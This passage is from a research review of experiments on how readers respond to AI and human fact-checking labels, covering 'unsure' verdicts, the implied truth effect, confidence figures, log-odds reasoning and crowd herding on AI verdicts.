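An earlier and larger experiment found that a fact-checker's doubt can lower belief instead. *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports on 11,145 Americans, mostly aged 18 to 36. The experiment used ten rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes had listed as unproven. Participants rated a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), saw one of five hypothetical fact-checking messages or none, and rated it again.

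Two of the messages were "Mostly True" and "Mostly False". The other three expressed different kinds of doubt:

- "Mixed Evidence" meant that fact-checkers' decisions covered the whole range from true to false.
- "Divided Evidence" meant that fact-checkers were sharply split between true and false.
- "Lack of Evidence" meant that there was not enough information to judge.

People who saw "Lack of Evidence" gave final ratings 0.21 points lower than people who saw no message. That is about a fifth of one step on the scale, but it brought their ratings close to those of people who saw "Mostly False". Neither "Mixed Evidence" nor "Divided Evidence" changed ratings significantly compared with no message. "Lack of Evidence" lowered ratings among liberals, moderates and conservatives, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance among liberals.

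Park and colleagues attribute the drop to an aversion to uncertainty and call it a bias. The drop could also be sensible, since finding no evidence counts against a rumour that should have left some if it were true. Because all the rumours were unproven, the experiment had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it can't show whether "Lack of Evidence" made people more or less accurate.

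The results still matter for a system that shows the same "unsure" label for every kind of doubt, because readers may react differently to conflicting evidence than to missing evidence.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Participants' starting views are a poor explanation for the difference between the two experiments. If "unsure" moves people towards the middle, belief in false headlines should rise, as it did in the ChatGPT experiment. But in the rumour experiment, 53% of people first leaned towards "false" and only 27% towards "true", so a move towards the middle would also have raised their average rating, whereas "Lack of Evidence" lowered it.

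The other verdicts people saw may matter more. ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so "unsure" was mild by comparison, and participants who noticed the pattern could have taken it as partial endorsement of the headline. Participants in the rumour experiment seem to have rated only one rumour each, so they had no "false" verdicts to compare with "Lack of Evidence".

The wording was also very different. According to DeVerna and colleagues, when ChatGPT was unsure, it often said that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened. Calling the event possible could sound like mild support, and the rest of the reply describes what the chatbot knows. "Lack of Evidence" instead describes the claim, and a reader can easily take it to mean that the people making the claim have failed to back it up.

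The source of an "unsure" verdict could change its meaning in a similar way. The messages about the rumours presented the decisions of fact-checkers, whose job is to look for evidence. Their failure to find any is better evidence about a claim than a chatbot's admission that it has no information. Research on warnings is of limited help here because it compares how strongly people react to a warning, not whether they read "unsure" as closer to true or to false. Horne concludes from earlier studies that trust in the source of a warning matters to some degree, but that the studies disagree about which source works best. In one experiment described by Epstein and colleagues, warnings from fact-checkers seemed to work better than warnings from machine learning, but that advantage did not reappear in a follow-up that left out the names of the news sources.

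The claims also differed. The headlines came with a picture and a publisher's name, which could make a false story look credible when the fact check didn't contradict it. The rumours had no established answer and covered food, health and entertainment as well as politics.

Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so any of them could be responsible, as could the small number of headlines. I think the wording and the surrounding verdicts are the most likely explanations, but a direct test would be easy to design.

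An experiment could show different people the same claim with "I couldn't check this", "I searched and found no support" or "Reliable sources disagree", and vary how many of the surrounding claims the system labels false.

### When no label looks like approval

A system can also abstain by showing no label. Readers may then take the missing label as a sign that the claim is true. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen when only some false headlines carry warnings.

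The effect doesn't require careless reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability t of being true, and that fact-checkers have checked it with probability c. If they never make mistakes and put a warning on every false headline they check, then:

P(true, given no warning) = t / (t + (1 − t) × (1 − c))

This simplifies the paper's model, which also allows for errors by fact-checkers. If t is 50%, a headline without a warning has a 67% chance of being true when fact-checkers check half of all headlines, and a 53% chance when they check a tenth. If they also label the true headlines they check, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, so its chance of being true stays at 50%.

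In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag lowered perceived accuracy by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale for the tagged headlines and raised it by 1.1 points for the untagged ones.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The "FALSE" stamp was more prominent and appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones.

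| Labels shown | Would share false headlines stamped "FALSE" | Would share false headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of people thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16% and removed the implied truth effect, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

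The stamp lowered sharing by 13.7 points for headlines that had it and raised sharing by 6.4 points for headlines that didn't, so warnings would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if fewer than about 32% of false headlines had one. The break-even point on a platform could be lower, because people who know that fact-checkers cover few posts should read less into a missing warning.

Recent experiments have found similar effects with labels on AI-generated images. In Germany, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that labelling some images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about a fifth as large as the drop in perceived authenticity for labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found an increase for unlabelled content, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total.

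Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people and found that labelling AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels described only how an image was made, so a missing label was no evidence that a claim was true.

None of these experiments tested an AI fact-checker that examined a claim and then stayed silent. Readers would plausibly treat its silence the same way, but this is an inference. The risk applies mainly to software that labels posts in a feed, since someone who asks a chatbot about a claim will notice if it doesn't answer.

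Silent abstention could be worse than ordinary gaps in coverage, because a system that shows "false" only when it is very confident leaves some of the most suspect claims unlabeled.

| System's assessment | Posts | False posts | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly false | 60 | 60 | "False" |
| 60% likely to be false | 50 | 30 | None |
| Probably true | 890 | 10 | None |

Of the 940 posts without a label, 40 (about 4%) are false, compared with 10% of all the posts. Readers who trust unlabelled posts a little more than before are therefore right to do so on average. But the system has already identified 50 of the unlabelled posts as more likely false than true, and it shows them the same way as the rest.

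Showing "unsure" beside those 50 posts would separate them from the other 890. But readers who took the label as partial support for a post, as some of DeVerna's participants may have done, would still believe too many of the 50. "Probably false (about 60%)" would show readers which way the evidence points, and those who need more certainty before dismissing a post could still treat it as undecided.

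## How readers weigh the verdict, its confidence and their own view

A reader who sees "Probably false (about 60%)" often already has an opinion of the claim, from memory or from how plausible it sounds. How much the verdict should change that opinion depends on both the reader's prior confidence and the system's.

### How the two should combine

Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and the reader and the system base their views on independent evidence. The reader can then combine the two views by adding their log-odds:

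log-odds = ln(P(true) / P(false))

Log-odds are 0 when a claim is as likely to be true as false, positive when it is more likely true, and negative when it is more likely false.

A reader who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true starts with log-odds of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If the system answers "false" with 80% confidence, it gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, or log-odds of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The two log-odds sum to −0.54, which converts to a probability of about 37%.

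| What the reader sees | Log-odds from the system | Reader's new probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| "False", 80% confidence | −1.39 | 37% |
| "False", 55% confidence | −0.20 | 66% |
| "False", from a system known to be right 75% of the time | −1.10 | 44% |

A reader shown only the verdict ends up 44% confident that the claim is true, whether the system's confidence was 80% or 55%. The mistake is more serious at 55%, because the reader stops believing a claim they should still consider probably true.

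Under this rule, a verdict that contradicts the reader should change their mind only if the system is surer than they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a theoretical paper on using an AI's confidence, uses the term "switch-point" for the system's confidence level at which it and the reader are equally accurate. For a reader who is 70% sure, the switch-point is 70%.

Confidence figures could help readers decide when to accept a verdict and when to keep their own view. Suppose a system gives half its verdicts at 95% confidence and half at 55%, and is right at those rates, or 75% of the time overall. A reader working alone is right 70% of the time on both halves. Without the figures, the reader does best by accepting every verdict, and is right 75% of the time. With them, the reader can accept the 95% verdicts, keep their own view on the rest and be right 82.5% of the time. A reader with no view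 of their own should accept every verdict either way, so the figures wouldn't make them more accurate, but they would know how firmly to believe each verdict.

Few readers will calculate how much weight to give the verdict, its confidence and their own view, but they might learn a good policy from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn the best policy more efficiently when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with their own. Roughly, this means that an outcome is never less likely when both the AI and the person consider it more likely. To learn, people also need to find out who was right, and readers of fact-checks often don't.

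### What breaks the rule

The calculation assumes that the system is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. If it is right on only 60% of them, the reader in the example should end up 61% sure that the claim is true, not 37%. Relying on the stated confidence would lead them to reject a claim that is more likely true than false. Some tests on fact-checking data have found average gaps of 20 percentage points or more between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

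The reader's own probability must also be calibrated. Beyond Accuracy assumes this for simplicity, but a reader who is right only half the time when they say "70%" has no evidence to add.

An uneven base rate requires a correction. If the reader and the system have both taken into account how common true claims are, adding their log-odds counts that information twice, so the reader has to subtract it once:

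combined log-odds = reader's log-odds + system's log-odds − base-rate log-odds

Suppose 90% of the claims in a feed are true. A reader who gives one claim a 70% chance of being true must have some reason to doubt it, and a system's estimate of 20% reflects a much stronger reason. If those reasons are independent, the combined probability that the claim is true is about 6%, far below the 37% in the original example.

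Shared evidence is harder to correct for. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is false because of a newspaper article, and the system also rates the claim false with 80% confidence. The reader should become 94% sure if the system relied on different evidence, but stay at 80% if it relied on the same article. The system shows 80% in both cases, but a list of its sources would let the reader recognise the article.

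### How much weight people give the verdict

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, estimated how people weigh an AI verdict against their own impression and other people's judgements. They reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 groups of 11 people. Each group's members judged the same news story one after another. Each person gave an initial answer, saw the final answers of those before them, and then gave a final answer. A third of the groups saw no AI verdict, a third saw one before giving their initial answers, and a third saw one afterwards.

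The AI was right on 75% of the stories, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time in a pilot study. By the log-odds rule, one AI verdict should therefore count as much as about 18 human impressions, and participants who knew both accuracies should have followed the AI every time.

Readers gave the verdict much less weight than that. Among people who saw it after their initial answer, it counted for about half as much as their own impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67) and about as much as 3.5 other people's judgements. That second figure was 6.1 in the groups that saw the verdict first, which suggests that an early verdict has more influence.

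People's reluctance to change an answer they have just given may partly explain the estimate of one half. Someone who reads a post with a label already attached has not yet given an answer, so they might give the verdict more weight.

Readers also vary widely around this average. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI's verdict, and about 20% gave the verdict at least as much weight as their own impression. The model could not clearly classify the other 34%. A display designed for the average reader could therefore be too cautious for the first group and not cautious enough for the second.

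A smaller experiment recorded what people did when they disagreed with the AI. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had 70 people judge 25 short news items before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was wrong on ten of the items, a deliberately high share. Some items came with no AI advice, some with only the verdict, and some with the verdict and one of three kinds of explanation that highlighted influential words.

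Yao's "prediction-only" condition also displayed the model's score, the probability it assigned to the chosen label. Every participant who saw a verdict saw a score too, so the thesis cannot show what the score added to the verdict's effect.

People changed their answers on 19.9% of items with AI advice and 3.1% without it. Of the 278 changes they made after seeing advice, 269 were to the AI's answer. Yao's counts imply that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 60% of the time when it was right and 41% when it was wrong. They were somewhat selective, but they gave up 160 correct answers and only 109 wrong ones because they had often been right when the AI was wrong. In the prediction-only condition, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.6%.

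The AI was 60% accurate, which was lower than the participants' own accuracy, so most of them would have done better to ignore it. They could not have known this, and the same willingness to switch would have looked sensible if the AI had been more accurate.

People's own confidence and the AI's displayed confidence score were both associated with their answers in the direction the rule predicts. When people initially disagreed with the AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in their own confidence was associated with roughly half the odds of adopting its answer. The same increase in the displayed score was associated with about 33% higher odds that their final answer would match the AI's. But each item always had the same score, and high-scoring items may have been more persuasive for other reasons, so Yao does not treat this as an effect of the score.

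Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough to make them follow it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. On a difficult task, participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. If the 76% figure held for these questions, accepting every answer would have raised their accuracy to about that level. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

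People in that study also became more confident after seeing an explanation, though it did not make them more accurate. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. A reader who feels surer after such an explanation might be less willing to change their mind when they next see contrary evidence.

Readers may also feel surer of their own decisions when a system shows high confidence. In the January 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, people used verdicts with high certainty more often and were surer of their decisions about them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that their confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. It differed less between correct and wrong verdicts, averaging about 5.8 and 5.7. The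 certainty figures in that experiment did not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones, so any extra confidence they gave people was unjustified. As with reliance, though, differences between the claims could explain part of the gap in people's confidence between high- and low-certainty verdicts.

Readers also respond to the verdict itself. In the headline experiment by Hoq and colleagues, participants gave headlines that matched their politics higher accuracy ratings when ChatGPT called them accurate and much lower ratings when it called them inaccurate. Politics changed the response to the labels only slightly. The labels accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings that other factors left unexplained, while the interaction between label and political leaning accounted for less than 1%. The labels probably also reflected how plausible the headlines were.

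People may resist a confident verdict if it accuses someone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied a fictitious lie detector's accuracy, its confidence and whether it judged a statement truthful, and found that people incorrectly rejected confident accusations of lying. Calling a claim "false" is a milder accusation than calling a person a liar, but readers may react similarly when the claim comes from a friend or a politician they support.

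### When a crowd has seen the same verdict

On a social network, readers see other people's reactions as well as the system's verdict. Those reactions are useful evidence if people formed them independently, but much less useful if everyone was responding to the same verdict.

Lu and colleagues use a threshold they call the Gateway to describe when this happens. In their model, each person has a private impression that is right with probability q, and everyone sees the same AI verdict, which is right with probability α. People judge the claim in turn. Each person adds up the log-odds from their own impression, the AI verdict and the earlier judgements, then publicly states the more likely answer.

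If α is at least as high as q, the first person follows the AI whatever their own impression. The second person learns nothing from that judgement, so they are in the same position and also follow the AI. The same is true of everyone after them, so the public record fills up with judgements that only repeat the AI's verdict.

If α is lower than q, people's own impressions enter the record at first. Suppose impressions are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 60% of the time, and it says "false". Its log-odds of −0.41 are too weak to outweigh the first person's impression, which is worth 0.85 in either direction, so the first person says what they think. What happens next depends on their answer:

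- If they say "false", the total becomes −1.25. This outweighs anyone's impression, so everyone afterwards says "false".
- If they say "true", the total becomes 0.44, and the second person still follows their own impression. Another "true" makes everyone afterwards say "true", while a "false" returns the total to −0.41.

Even a weak AI verdict can stop a crowd from adding independent judgement once one person agrees with it. In this example, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when the AI is wrong. Above the threshold, the crowd always settles on the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

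When people follow the AI's verdict, their agreement looks much more convincing than it should. If ten people whose impressions are right 70% of the time independently call a claim false, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If all ten are following an AI that is right 85% of the time, the odds are less than 6 to 1. Someone reading the comments would see the same ten judgements in both cases.

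The average participant in the reanalysed experiment gave the AI less weight than their own impression, which put them below the threshold. The 20% who gave the AI at least equal weight were at or above the threshold. A real comment section would probably contain both kinds of people, making it difficult to tell how much independent evidence the comments provide.

A crowd sometimes does better to follow the AI from the start than to preserve its members' independent judgement. Under the model, if people's own impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd should do this only when the AI is more than 84.5% accurate. Lu and colleagues use the 70% figure in their simulations, but impressions in the experiment were right just 51.5% of the time, which lowers the threshold to about 53%. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, so participants' reluctance to follow it outright made them less accurate.

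The model treats the AI's verdict as simply true or false, and Lu and colleagues leave the display of confidence to future work. The model could be extended by applying the threshold separately to each verdict, though this is reasoning, not an experimental result. If readers' own impressions are right 70% of the time and they see verdicts without confidence levels from a system that is 75% accurate, they would follow it on every claim, including those where its confidence is only 55%.

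In the simulations, when people trusted an AI that was right 55% of the time as if it were better than they were, the crowd was right about 55% of the time, compared with 77% when they gave the AI its proper weight. Showing "55%" beside doubtful verdicts might therefore keep people contributing their own judgement where the AI most needs correcting. It would do less for people who follow the AI regardless of its confidence, and a wrong verdict shown with high confidence could still override everyone's judgement.

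Lu and colleagues suggest giving different users predictions from different AI models as another remedy. In a simulation with a mix of sceptical and trusting users and an AI that was 85% accurate, this raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. But the simulation assumed that the models' errors were independent. Real models often learn from similar data and search the same web, so the gain would probably be smaller.

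People who consult several tools themselves can also mistake agreement between the tools for independent confirmation. Ten of the 22 people in the study using *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* settled on a verdict only once several tools agreed. One participant was "mostly sure" of an answer when the two AI tools agreed, and considered it "100% correct" if the participant's own chart did too.

Both AI tools used the dataset the participant had uploaded, so they could misinterpret a column in the same way. A chart made by hand is a better check on the AI's calculations, although it can't reveal an error in the data. Participants often made such checks, opening the chart builder after the automatic checker 55 times. One participant began relying mainly on charts after the checker gave a wrong verdict.

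The automatic checker gave a confidence figure with every verdict, so the study cannot show whether people would have looked for agreement more often without one. Most participants were also experienced with data and charts. Readers who are not may have only the AI tools to compare, and one participant who found charts too demanding did rely on AI tools.

### Verdicts with and without a confidence figure

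*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the fact-checking study that comes closest to comparing a verdict alone with the same verdict plus its confidence. Participants checked individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and could search the web. An AI assistant researched each sentence 50 times and gave the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

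The researchers compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, one saw only the assistant's verdict, and another saw the verdict with a confidence rating such as "low (65%)". Other groups saw combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Neither people who saw only the verdict nor people who also saw the confidence were significantly more accurate than people who worked without help. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, people who saw the verdict with confidence did significantly worse than people without help (p = 0.042). People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but not significantly (p above 0.054).

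These results don't show that the confidence figure caused overreliance. The two p-values fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 cut-off but may be very close together. Showing that the figure did harm would require comparing the two groups with each other, and the researchers do not report such a test. In another pair of groups, which also saw the evidence and reasoning, people overrelied on the assistant both with and without the figure. When the assistant was right, they were right 84% of the time with the figure and 86% without it.

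Even so, showing a low confidence figure beside the verdict did not prevent people from being misled. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, and people working alone did better. Someone following the log-odds rule would seldom have let such a weak verdict overturn a firm view.

The experiment provides little evidence about high confidence figures because participants saw only sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower. They therefore could not use the figure to tell which verdicts were safe to accept. In ordinary use, most of the assistant's verdicts had high confidence, and a contrast between 95% and 60% might be more useful than one between 70% and 60%.

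People did best when they saw only search results and quoted evidence, without the assistant's verdict or confidence. They were right 79.3% of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people working alone, and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the evidence helped when the verdict was correct and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This display was also significantly better overall than the verdict with confidence.

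Even that benefit disappeared as people became more skilled. In a later round, people working alone were 82.7% accurate across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. Professional fact-checkers might respond more like these practised participants than like the beginners, although the experiment did not include any.

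Research on other tasks has found clearer effects on reliance. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared people who saw only an AI's decision with people who also saw an explanation of its confidence. The second group was more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and overconfident, but less likely to follow it when it was wrong and its confidence was appropriately low. The net effect of showing confidence therefore depends on how often the system is highly confident when it is wrong.

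Better-directed trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. An early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), used a prediction task in which people and the AI could perform about equally well. It tested whether showing the AI's confidence would lead people to trust it more when its confidence was higher, and whether this would improve their accuracy. According to Yao's summary, showing confidence helped people distinguish more certain cases from less certain ones but did not automatically improve joint performance.

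One possible reason is that people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. In the earlier example, a reader who was right 70% of the time, whatever the system's confidence, could raise their accuracy from 75% to 82.5% by using the confidence figures. Now suppose the reader is right on 85% of the claims where the system's confidence is 95%, but on only 55% of those where it is 55%. They are still right 70% of the time overall, but using the figures can't raise their accuracy above 75%, because their own view is no better than the system's verdict on the doubtful claims.

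People may also give a calibrated figure too much or too little weight. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under uncertainty tend to give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. The adjustment improved people's decisions. On a fact-checker, however, the adjusted number could no longer match how often the verdicts are correct, which would mislead readers who take it literally.

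In the study by Jain and colleagues, as the assistant's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped more steeply than people's did. The researchers used this difference by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and taking a majority vote of human raters on the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. They did not show anyone the confidence figure.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
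|---|---|
| Majority vote of people working alone | 80.6% |
| Assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Assistant, with people working alone on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| Assistant, with people using its evidence on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new ones. The method also requires several people to judge each doubtful claim, which is possible for a newsroom or platform but not for a single reader. An organisation with enough reviewers may find the confidence figure more useful for deciding which claims people should check than for displaying beside the verdict.
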